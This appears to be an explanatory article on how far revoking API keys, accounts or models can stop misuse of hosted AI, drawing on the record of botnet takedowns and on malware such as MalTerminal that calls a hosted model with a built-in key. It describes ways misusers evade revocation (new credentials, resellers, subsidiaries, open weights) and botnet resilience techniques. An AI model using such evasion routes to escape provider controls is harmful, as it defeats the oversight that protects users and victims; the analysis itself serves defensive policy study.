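# Revoking API access as a way to shut down misused AI, and how long it lasts

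## How access to a hosted model is granted and withdrawn

Most people who use a strong AI model never hold a copy of it. They connect over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on machines its provider controls. A user's program sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Each request carries a credential, which the provider accepts as proof of permission. The credential can be an API key (a long secret string), a session token or an account login. Revocation means that the provider disables a credential or an account, cuts off a customer, or withdraws a whole model.

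A provider can revoke access remotely and at any hour, so people often cite revocation as a reason to think that misused AI can be shut down. If a criminal uses a hosted model to write malicious software, for example, the company can cancel the key and end the model's help. A similar but broader claim in AI safety, the off-switch argument, is that a dangerous AI system is tolerable because people can turn it off. Whether cancelling a key stops the misuse depends on who sees the request, what else the cancellation affects, and what the user does next.

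### One request and the parties that can refuse it

A small company might build an app that answers customers' questions with Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic. When a customer types a question, the app sends it with the company's API key. In the simplest arrangement, the request goes directly to Anthropic, whose servers check the key, run the model and return the answer. Anthropic is then the only party outside the company that can refuse the request.

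Often a cloud company is also involved. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude through two services. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and sets the limits on its use, while AWS does both for Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS runs automated checks on Bedrock for breaches of its own terms and the model developer's. It may suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or fails to answer questions. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, AWS keeps most customers' traffic for up to 30 days for these checks and does not share it with Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore know little about someone who misuses its model through Bedrock.

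Access can also go through an authorised intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to model providers. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that an app can label each of its end users, and that OpenRouter sends a scrambled version of the label to the provider. Without labels, the provider cannot tell the app's users apart, so a block provoked by one of them can affect the whole account.

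A provider can also refuse access by degrees. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. It may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks. In a clear violation, it blocks the end user's identifier, which it currently cannot unblock. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI also asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts in their apps, because the block applies only to an identifier and the person behind it can sign up again.

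### The levels of revocation

| Level | What stops working | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Every program that uses the key | The rightful owner, if a thief was using it |
| Account | All keys and sessions under one login | The rightful owner, if an intruder was using it |
| Organisation | All of one customer's accounts | Colleagues, and users of any app the customer runs |
| Region | Customers in a country, or under owners based there | Lawful users in that country, and its firms' subsidiaries abroad |
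| Whole model | Every request to that model | Every customer |

Cancelling a key is routine enough that providers automate it. Anthropic's *API key best practices* describes how GitHub, where programmers store and share code, scans public projects for exposed Claude keys and reports them to Anthropic, which deactivates them without waiting for the owner. OpenAI may restrict access to an account when activity suggests an intruder, and may disable an account if its holder does not complete a required identity or age check.

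A mistaken revocation does more harm when it covers a whole organization. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off the company Belo, which had more than 60 accounts, and sent an email that did not explain which rule anyone had broken. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access came back after 15 hours and that the cause was apparently a false positive. Waiting for stronger evidence before revoking access reduces such mistakes but gives real misusers more time.

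Firms can evade regional bans. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that firms from unsupported regions, including China, kept gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It responded by barring any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such firms, wherever it operates.

Whole models are rarely withdrawn, but on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to disable both models for everybody to be sure of complying. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*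 (2026). Anthropic needed AWS to carry out part of the shutdown, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported AWS's announcement that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, after the government lifted its restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

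A provider can stop a model for everyone within an evening, but it rarely wants to. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to this one. Cancelling a single key leaves nearly all of them unaffected, but it does little to hinder a misuser who has another key.

### Models that nobody can recall

None of these levels exists for an open-weight model once people have copies of it. Its developer publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters), and anyone can download them and run the model without permission. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to rescind access among five properties that set such models apart. The developer can ask download sites to take the files down, but existing copies keep working and their holders can pass them on. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication. *AI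 Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer whose weights leak will be unable to shut down what others build with them.

Open-weight models are a partial exception when people run them on rented machines, as many do. Kapoor and colleagues note that a company specialising in hosting models knows which ones it is serving and could help monitor them. Such a host can also close a customer's account, but the customer can take the same weights to another host or run them at home.

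Computer security offers an older example of cutting off a remote operator. A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator controls through command and control (C2) servers or channels. Sinkholing redirects the infected computers to a server run by defenders, so that the operator's orders no longer reach them. According to *SinkMiner*, by Rahbarinia, Perdisci and colleagues, defenders usually do this by changing the internet's address records for the C2 domain names. Shadowserver, an organisation that runs sinkholes, has redirected nearly 3 million devices from a single botnet, BADBOX 2.0, according to NCSC Ireland's *HTTP events*.

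Revoking API access resembles taking down a botnet in that defenders cut a connection the operator depends on, and the operator remains free to build another. But botnet defenders must first take over something that criminals control, whereas a model's provider already runs the machines.

### The case for hosting, and the reply from defenders of open release

The idea that a provider keeps control of a model by hosting it goes back at least to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API in June 2020 and did not publish. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Selling access would pay for research, few outsiders could have run such large models anyway, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict how people would use the model, and with an open release "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". The company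 promised to terminate access for harassment, spam and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns), among other things. It also admitted only approved customers at first and reviewed each application before launch.

OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that, over two years of running the API, misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. This gives providers a good reason to want access they can adjust later, but it also means they may fail to detect misuse because they are watching for the wrong thing.

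In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane developed the practice into a general theory. He argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can lend out the tool while keeping the information. Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Shevlane thought both worked far better in the cloud, where the developer can monitor use, limit the number of queries, block rule-breakers and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. None of this is possible with published information, which the developer cannot take back and recipients can pass on. He also considered time-limited licence keys for models on users' own machines, but judged them less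 secure.

Shevlane also addressed the objection that this arrangement concentrates power in AI companies. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He thought open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over what others do with it.

Developers have since restricted access further. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, after a government request in June 2026, and in September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

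Defenders of open release mostly accept that it is irreversible, but they dispute how much risk it adds. Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with an open model than they could already do with closed models, web search or older software. Their test requires an analyst to identify the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, show what the open model adds, consider how easily new defences could meet it, and state the assumptions. They applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They also worked through two examples of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, though that judgement dates from February 2024 and may be out of date because models have improved since. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable,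 with no good defence in sight.

The paper's framework also applies to revocation, because it rules out comparing open models with an idealised closed one. According to the paper, developers of closed models can block misusers "in theory", but the analyst has to examine how well the existing safeguards work. The provider must tell, for example, whether a request to find flaws in a piece of code comes from an attacker or from the engineer who has to repair it.

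Openness has benefits as well as risks. Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, reproducible scientific research, and a wider say over what models may do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models reduce single points of failure.

OpenAI used both lines of reasoning when it published the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model as an attacker might and concluded that even then it fell short of the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk. OpenAI also checked what the release would add. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. But that finding weakens the case for hosting as a safeguard. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*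 (2024) observes that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, misusers can switch to it.

### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the claim that revocation shuts misuse down needs five premises:

1. The misuse depends on the hosted model, so that it fails without the model's answers.
2. The provider notices the misuse in time and cuts it off.
3. The revoked user cannot soon return. Return to the same model, or re-entry, may run through a new credential or through a reseller, an unauthorised service that passes on its customers' requests with credentials it holds.
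4. No adequate substitute exists, either from another provider or as a local fallback, meaning a model that runs on the misuser's or a victim's own machine.
5. The provider is willing to act, even when this costs it customers or hits bystanders.

Therefore the misuse stops and stays stopped.

The argument is valid, but it depends on all five premises holding at once. If each premise held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). At 80% each, the figure falls to 33%. The premises are surely not independent. Someone with money and skill can get new accounts and can also run a model at home, so premises 3 and 4 will tend to fail for the same people. Revocation may therefore work well against casual misusers but badly against determined ones.

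Revocation still has value even if it rests on a false premise, because a misuser who returns after a week has lost a week of access. It is therefore more useful to ask how long a revocation lasts, which can be measured in three ways.

Three quantities describe the effect of revoking access. The first is the time from the start of misuse until it stops. If the misuser has only one credential, this is the credential's lifetime, or how long it works before it is revoked. The second is the time until misuse resumes by any route. If the misuser resumes with a new credential, this is the replacement time. The third is the share of capability that the misuser never regains. It depends on the capability gap, which is the difference between what the hosted model could do for the misuser and what the best available substitute can do. If the hosted model completed 80 of a misuser's 100 tasks and the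 substitute completes 60, revocation has removed a quarter of the capability, provided that the misuser cannot regain access to the hosted model and the substitute does not improve.

A revocation can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a provider catches a fraudster within an hour but the same person is back on the same model by evening, the provider has acted quickly and achieved almost nothing durable. Another provider may take three months to notice an intruder but then force them permanently onto a much weaker model. That revocation is durable, though it does nothing about the harm done in the first three months.

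## Botnet takedowns and how long they lasted

Police forces, security companies and internet providers have been cutting botnets off from their operators since the late 2000s. Some were running again within a day, others took months to return, and a few never did. The operators usually stayed free, so the record shows how quickly they could rebuild.

### How defenders cut the connection

An infected computer has to connect to its operator before it can receive commands. In the most common design, the malware contains a domain name, which the computer looks up in the domain name system (DNS) to get the numerical internet address of the command-and-control (C2) server. It then contacts the server at that address. Defenders can intervene at the server, the domain name, or the network that connects the server to the internet.

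Seizing the server is the most direct method. In late 2011 the authorities ended DNSChanger by physically seizing its servers, which had sent the users of some 300,000 computers to fraudulent websites. A seized server may also hold evidence about the operator. But the operator can rent another server and point the old domain name at it, and the infected computers will then find the new server without any change to the malware.

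Defenders therefore often target the domain name as well. They usually need to take a court order or a formal complaint to the registrar (the company that sold the domain) or the registry (the organisation that runs every domain with an ending such as .org). The registrar or registry can then remove the domain from the DNS, so that lookups fail, or point it to a sinkhole. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, by Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, notes that some sinkholes imitate the C2 server, which keeps the malware from trying another domain.

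Sinkholing a botnet's domains relies on the registrar's honesty. In 2009 a working group sinkholed the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers. *Beheading Hydras*, by Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, reports that the botnet's operators bribed a registrar to give them back control of the domains.

Defenders can also disconnect a whole network. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company that housed the C2 servers of several spam botnets. Spam fell by about two-thirds, but Nadji and colleagues report that it later returned to normal levels as the botnets moved to other hosts.

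### How operators prepare for a takedown

The simplest precaution against a takedown is to list spare servers or domains inside the malware. If the first does not respond, the infected computer tries the next. Defenders can usually find the whole list by analyzing a copy of the malware, and can then seize everything on it at once.

Malware that uses a domain generation algorithm calculates a new set of domain names every day, typically from the date, instead of relying on a fixed list. The operator runs the same calculation in advance, registers one of the names and waits for the infected computers to look it up. Defenders who work out the algorithm can calculate the names too, but they have to block all of them.

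Early versions of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from late 2008, generated about 250 domain names a day for defenders to block. A later version generated about 50,000 a day. If defenders failed to block one name in every 10,000, they would still block all 250 names on 97.5% of days (0.9999²⁵⁰), but they would block all 50,000 on fewer than 1% of days (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰). With 50,000 names, an average of five would remain open each day. The operator's work would hardly change, because registering a single open name is enough to regain contact with the infected computers.

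That contact would have been partial at first. Each computer with the later version tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so one open name would have reached about 1% of these computers per day. In a botnet of a million, the operator could still have sent new software to about 10,000 computers a day.

The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and internet bodies, took on the task anyway, reconstructing the algorithm and getting registries around the world to reserve the names before the operator could. Nadji and colleagues count this as a success because the operator never regained control by that route. But the work had to continue for as long as infected computers kept looking up the names. Alowaisheq and colleagues found that the group let three domains used by its own sinkholes expire in February 2011. Other people bought them, and tens of thousands of seized Conficker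 domains then pointed to servers the new owners controlled. Nearly 30,000 still did in July 2018.

Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server. Each infected computer keeps a list of others, and the computers pass orders to one another. Defenders have no single machine or domain name to seize, so they try to corrupt the lists by replacing the addresses of infected computers with the addresses of machines they control.

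In *P2PWNED* (2013), Rossow and colleagues modelled peer-to-peer botnets as graphs, estimated the size of all eleven then active, and tested several kinds of attack on them. According to Dark Reading's summary of the findings, many of these botnets were far more resilient than centralised ones, but long-term sinkholing could work against some, including a large botnet called ZeroAccess.

Removing some of a botnet's computers may achieve little, because the rest can form new links. Yen and Reiter (2012), in *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies*, simulated this with networks of 5,000 computers. They examined assortativity, the correlation between the number of links a computer has and the number its neighbours have, which earlier botnet models had ignored. In simulations of the rules that a real botnet, Waledac, used for exchanging lists, assortativity averaged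 0.39, higher than in typical social networks. Well-connected computers therefore tended to be linked to each other, which helped the network hold together when defenders removed some of them. The network also recovered well when the remaining computers could link to others a few steps away. Defenders did more lasting damage by removing computers that had many links but whose neighbours were seldom linked to one another, because these computers acted as bridges. The only real traffic that Yen and Reiter could check their simulations against came from 13 infected machines in one research network.

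Operators can also hide instructions where defenders are reluctant or unable to remove them. Malware may read the address of its next server from a social media profile or a shared document, which the company running the service can delete only after finding it. The Glupteba botnet announced replacement servers in Bitcoin transactions, which nobody can delete from the public blockchain. It was active again about six months after Google disrupted it in December 2021.

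### The record, from hours to years

| Target | Date | Method | Time to recovery | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam botnets at McColo | November 2008 | Providers disconnected the host | Months, for total spam | Botnets moved to other hosts |
| Zeus C2 servers | March 2010 | Loss of the hosts' internet connection | 48 hours, for about a third | Their provider found another connection |
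| Rustock | March 2011 | Server seizures and blocked backup domains | No return | Defenders closed the main and backup channels together |
| Kelihos.B | March 2012 | Peer-to-peer sinkhole | Under a day | The operators quickly built a near-copy |
| GameOver Zeus | June 2014 | Corrupted peer lists and blocked domains | No return of the original; a weaker variant in July | Defenders closed both channels |
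| Emotet | January 2021 | Server seizures and forced removal of the malware | Nearly ten months | Another botnet, TrickBot, helped to spread it again |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Redirected traffic and removal of the malware | Three to four months, on a small scale | The operators stayed free and sent new phishing emails |
| Lumma | May 2025 | Seizure of about 2,300 domains | Weeks | The operators moved to new hosts |
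| Danabot | May 2025 | Server seizures and criminal charges | Nearly six months | The malware's developers rebuilt its servers |
| Sality | August 2026 | Corrupted peer lists and domain seizures | Not yet known | Its operator could not update the old software |

Operators returned fastest when they had kept most of what they needed. In 2010, defenders knocked about 100 Zeus command-and-control servers offline, but the servers and the infected computers were all still in place. At least 30 control channels reconnected after their internet provider found a new company to link it to the rest of the internet, according to Sears in *Botnets Find New Internet Homes Quickly*.

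Defenders attacked Kelihos, a family of spam botnets, several times. A takedown in September 2011 stopped its known domains, but new variants emerged soon afterwards. In March 2012 a group of companies used sinkhole servers to take control of the second version, Kelihos.B, but a very similar network replaced it in less than a day. Security firms disagreed about whether the replacement was the same botnet. Kelihos did not come back after the final attempt in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested the alleged operator and defenders corrupted the botnet's peer lists.

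The operation against Qakbot, which ransomware gangs used to get into companies, was much more thorough than the early attempts on Kelihos. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the FBI got into the botnet's servers and identified more than 700,000 infected computers. The FBI then redirected their traffic through its own servers, which had the computers download a program that removed Qakbot. The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. In December 2023, a little over three months later, new phishing emails were spreading an updated version of Qakbot. The operators still had their software and the skill to use it.

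Lumma stole passwords and other data for paying customers, and it recovered within weeks of losing its domains. Its operators did not need the old infected computers, because each customer could infect new ones.

Rustock and GameOver Zeus show that a botnet takedown can last. In March 2011 Microsoft and US marshals seized Rustock's servers from hosting companies in seven American cities on the same day, and Microsoft arranged to block the botnet's fallback domains. GameOver Zeus used peer-to-peer links, with a domain generation algorithm as a backup, and defenders attacked both in June 2014. A variant without the peer-to-peer links appeared about five weeks later but never approached the size of the original.

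### Takedowns in 2026

Several botnets that defenders attacked in 2026 were far larger than these. In March, US authorities seized domains and other infrastructure behind four botnets that had allegedly controlled more than 3 million devices, and Canada and Germany took parallel action, according to CyberInsider's *US dismantles the world's largest IoT botnets Aisuru and Kimwolf*. They carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it fails. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a security firm had already slowed one of the four, Kimwolf, in January by publishing the flaw through which it spread.

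The largest operation took place in the Netherlands. The country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) reported that the botnet comprised at least 17 million infected computers, phones and other devices, controlled through 200 servers in the country. A security researcher had reported it to the NCSC, which informed the police. The police seized several servers as evidence, and the hosting provider took the botnet offline. The NCSC's English statement is dated 2 June, but TechNadu's *Massive 17-Million Device Botnet in the Netherlands Dismantled* (2026) dates the announcement to 28 May. SecurityWeek reports that the botnet allegedly powered a residential proxy network, a service that sends customers' traffic through other people's home connections so that it seems to come from there.

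The Dutch authorities could act without the worldwide coordination that Conficker required because all the known servers were in one country. But shutting down the 200 servers left the malware on 17 million devices. Their owners still have to remove it, and many will never know they had it.

In July the FBI and Google took down another proxy network, NetNut, and the related Popa botnet (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*).

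Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*, covered a European takedown in June of two malware services and StealC, a password-stealing program that criminals rent. Authorities dismantled StealC's network again that November, according to Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, so it had recovered, or survived in part, within five months.

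Sality had been running since 2003 when defenders disrupted it on 31 August 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) puts its size at 11 million infected devices. *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) cites Europol for a peak of up to one million machines and a total of 11 million internet addresses. One computer can have many addresses over the years, which explains the difference and makes one million the better guide to the botnet's peak size. By the time of the takedown, just over 15,000 infected computers remained.

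CrowdStrike, which led the technical work, explains in *Peer Pressure* (2026) why the Sality botnet lasted so long and how it ended. Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, so it kept finding new victims without any effort from its operator, and its peer-to-peer design meant there was no central server to seize. But its software accepted any machine that answered correctly as a member of the network. CrowdStrike joined and made the infected computers replace their real contacts with CrowdStrike's servers. The operator could not fix this weakness, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

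The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that police in four countries acted against domains that infected computers could otherwise have used to download new malware. Nobody announced an arrest, and The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* notes that the operator is still at large and may try to rebuild the botnet.

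### Studies of how well takedowns work

Several groups have tried to measure takedowns systematically, because individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument. Nadji and colleagues examined three Microsoft operations: the first against Kelihos, one against a group of Zeus botnets in March 2012, and one in September 2012 against 3322.org, a provider whose domains the Nitol botnet used. They started with the domains named in court documents and used DNS lookup records from a large North American internet provider to find other domains that had shared the same servers. They then divided the median daily number of lookups for these related domains by the median for the targeted domains. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed a lot.

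Counting only domains with known links to malware gave a ratio of 0.91 for Kelihos, 0.98 for Zeus and 13.8 for 3322.org, so the 3322.org takedown had missed most of the malicious traffic. Counting every domain with a bad reputation raised the ratios to 5.7, 3.9 and 19.0. This broader measure includes domains that nobody has yet tied to malware, but probably also some harmless ones.

The ratio measures how complete a takedown was in the two weeks around it, not how long it lasted. The Kelihos takedown scored best on the stricter measure, but the botnet returned. Nadji and colleagues found a peer-to-peer backup in samples of its malware from before the takedown and thought it might have helped the botnet return.

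Nadji and colleagues also looked at 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. They ran each botnet's malware in a laboratory, made its servers appear to be down, and compared a short run with one twice as long. If the malware contacted many more addresses in the longer run, it was probably generating domain names or searching for peers. Only three did this. Another 17 had a fixed list of spare domains, and 25 had no backup. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 by seizing domains alone.

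This prediction helps correct for the bias in the famous cases, most of which became famous because they were hard to stop. But it is based only on the malware's behaviour. Nobody took down the 42 botnets to test it, and it does not cover how their operators would have responded to a takedown.

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed operators after takedowns. It used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week from October 2015, to track three kinds of malware that defenders attacked during that time.

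- Dridex, which stole banking details, expanded its network of download servers throughout a 60-day sinkhole operation. Its activity declined only from the following March.
- Dorkbot's servers became less active for a short time after a sinkhole and seizure operation, but its downloads barely changed over the year.
- Upatre, a program that installed other malware, declined sharply after Russian police arrested the people behind Dyre, its main payload. Months later it was using new domains and new ways to spread.

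The Dridex result is the most surprising, and Ife and colleagues offer several explanations. The operators may have known about the takedown in advance and stepped up their work, or the sinkhole may have covered only C2 servers while the malware spread from other servers. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what each operation would have done without the takedown.

Ife and colleagues also summarise a study by Edwards and colleagues (2015), who modelled how much spam came from individual internet providers before and after takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. Those in which the authorities seized equipment lasted longest.

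The six-week figure also appears in recent work on DDoS-for-hire services, which launch attacks for paying customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examined two waves of website seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites from the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of the sites from the second wave returned, after a median of two days. But the replacement sites got 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, so a service can recover its website much sooner than its customers. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for six weeks at most, and the second had little effect.

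Seized domains can become available again. Alowaisheq and colleagues identified 625,692 domains that defenders had taken over, about 62% of them before any criminal had used them. More than half had since gone back on the market. Even among domains seized in the previous ten months, 14% were for sale again, although many infected computers were probably still trying to contact them. The researchers confirmed only two cases in which criminals had reused a released domain. In one, criminals used the domain to sell illegal pharmaceuticals between three separate seizures. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the test required both a second seizure and an archived copy of the website.

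### What separates a lasting takedown from a brief one

How long a takedown lasted depended in large part on whether it closed all of the botnet's backup channels. Defenders closed both main and backup channels for Rustock and GameOver Zeus, and neither botnet recovered. In December 2013 Microsoft, the FBI and Europol attacked ZeroAccess, which made money from fake clicks on advertisements. Nadji and Antonakakis estimated that 62% of its infrastructure survived, as Dark Reading reported. The takedown also left its peer-to-peer channel untouched, so the operators could still send every infected computer a new configuration.

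But missed channels cannot explain Qakbot's return, because the FBI controlled the botnet thoroughly enough to remove the malware. Closing every channel can shut down the existing network, but it does not prevent the same people from building another one.

Arrests are an obvious answer to that problem, and they may explain why Kelihos ended and Upatre declined. They are not essential, though. Nobody has arrested the alleged leader of GameOver Zeus, and Rustock ended without its operators going to prison. Arrests are also not always enough. Emotet returned after Ukrainian police detained two people, and Dridex expanded after one of its operators was arrested in August 2015. An arrest probably works best when it removes the person who holds the software and the contacts, because large groups can replace most of their members.

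Cleaning the infected computers helps their owners whatever the operator does next. It also makes it harder for the operator to rebuild the botnet, because that requires finding new victims. This may be why Emotet and Qakbot took months to return, while the Zeus servers of 2010, whose infected computers could still receive commands, took two days. Where defenders leave the machines infected, any mistake can let the operator regain control of them. CrowdStrike warns that malware installed through Sality is still active on victims' computers.

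Profit matters mainly in relation to the cost of rebuilding. ZeroAccess earned an estimated $2.7 million a month, so a rebuild costing $1 million would have paid for itself in about 11 days. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency over eight years through its main payload, or roughly $1,600 a month. The estimate is low because it excludes other payloads and the coins' later rise in value. Sality still lasted far longer than ZeroAccess because it cost almost nothing to run. But a botnet that earns so little may not be worth rebuilding.

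The difficulty of rebuilding is also the best guide to how the botnet record applies to hosted AI models. A botnet operator who loses hundreds of thousands of infected computers may need months to replace them. A user who loses an API key needs only another key, and someone with a pool of fraudulent accounts may already have one, much like a botnet operator with spare domains. In this respect, revocation is likely to fail sooner than a good botnet takedown. But because the provider runs the machines, it can revoke access again as often as it likes, without a court order, a cooperative registrar or police in several countries.

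### Publicity or progress

Some security researchers think companies carry out takedowns largely for publicity. In 2013 Brian Foster, chief technology officer of the security company Damballa, criticised the industry for haphazard takedowns that missed backup channels and led to no arrests. He wrote that the method did not matter if the purpose was marketing. Other critics accused Microsoft of disrupting a Zeus botnet that researchers had already sinkholed, which deprived the researchers of a source of information.

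Richard Boscovich of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit replied, also in Dark Reading, that the number of surviving botnets was too narrow a measure. He pointed to the computers that owners had cleaned, greater public awareness, and closer cooperation between companies and police. Microsoft had said from the start that it aimed to make ZeroAccess's operators rebuild and did not expect to eliminate the botnet.

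Both sides had a commercial interest. Damballa sold anti-botnet products, employed a co-author of *Beheading Hydras* and supplied much of that study's data. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have announced their own successes. Good evidence supports Foster's complaint about missed backup channels. His broader point is harder to judge, because a company that wants publicity can still do useful work.

The later history of ZeroAccess supports Boscovich more than the critics expected. Within weeks of the takedown, Microsoft reported that the operators had sent an update containing the words "white flag" and had apparently given up. Some infected computers resumed click fraud the following March, but the botnet never regained its former size. Legal pressure may have mattered more than the technical damage, which really was incomplete.

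A delay can also be valuable in itself. If defenders had stopped all of ZeroAccess's income for two weeks, its operators would have lost about $1.3 million. People whom a botnet would have robbed during a shutdown keep their money even if the botnet later returns. The critics are right that this benefit is smaller than the word "takedown" implies, and Microsoft came to prefer "disruption".

Judgments of how long the McColo takedown worked depend heavily on the measure used. Nadji and colleagues say its effect wore off, since total spam returned to its old level. The security company FireEye told Dark Reading that the takedown had permanently reduced spam and that the botnets concerned no longer sent any. These accounts conflict less if the old botnets shut down and new ones took over their business. In that case, the takedown would have succeeded in stopping particular botnets but made little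 difference to the amount of spam people received a year later.

The choice of cases skews the record both in favor of takedowns and against them. Nadji and colleagues chose three takedowns partly because they were prominent, and Ife and colleagues took the few that fell within their year of data. Defenders tend to attack botnets that are large or that they believe they can beat. Nobody managed to take down Sality for most of its 23 years, so a list of takedowns would have left it out. In the other direction, researchers rarely study small botnets that disappear after a single complaint to a registrar.

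Researchers may also think a botnet has shut down when it has only changed its name. Dyre seemed to be finished after the arrests in Moscow. A year later a similar program called TrickBot appeared, and security researchers suspect that some of the same developers wrote it. TrickBot helped Emotet return in 2021. An AI provider that counts closed accounts has the same problem, because a banned user who returns under another name looks like a new customer.

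## Malware that depends on a hosted model

Some malware running on victims' computers now sends requests to a hosted AI model and acts on the answers. This ought to be the easiest kind of misuse to shut down, because if the malware cannot work without the answers, the provider can disable every copy by cancelling one credential. So these programs are a favourable test of the first premise, that the misuse depends on the hosted model.

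### Searching for keys inside malware

The strongest case for revocation comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Its researchers reasoned that malware that uses a commercial model usually has to carry an API key and a prompt (the written instructions for the model). Anyone who gets a copy of the malware can look for both.

Each provider's keys have a recognisable format. The researchers wrote search rules for these formats and ran them over a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro report in *LABScon25 Replay* that the search found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys.

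Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, explains that these 7,000 files were mainly accidental leaks and that only some had links to real malware. The total is therefore better evidence of careless programming than of how much AI-enabled malware exists. To find the malware, the researchers also searched for prompts and used a language model to judge whether each one had a malicious purpose. According to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, they concentrated on files with several keys because a malware author may include spares.

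SentinelLABS argued that built-in keys make malware fragile. If all copies share one key, cancelling it cuts them all off from the model. Unlike Conficker, such malware has no fallback, and the operator cannot repair the copies on victims' computers without some other way to reach them.

There is good evidence that such keys stop working. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a separate search of VirusTotal that found 647 keys. The researchers tested each key with a request that only checked whether the provider would accept it, and about 99.5% failed. The three that still worked were Google keys in recently uploaded Android apps. Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and automatically cancel any they find, though some keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners. Because many of the files were old, the test does not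 show how quickly the keys stopped working.

It also covers only keys in files that somebody had uploaded. A spy who infects a handful of computers may go unnoticed for months, and the key will work throughout unless the provider spots the misuse itself. The SentinelLABS search for built-in keys is also biased toward the malware that is easiest to disable, because malware that receives its key after installation has no key in the file to find.

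### From built-in keys to borrowed ones

MalTerminal, which SentinelLABS found through this search, may be the earliest malware that uses a language model as it runs. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised testing. MalTerminal relied on an interface that OpenAI has since retired, so a new key alone would not make it work again.

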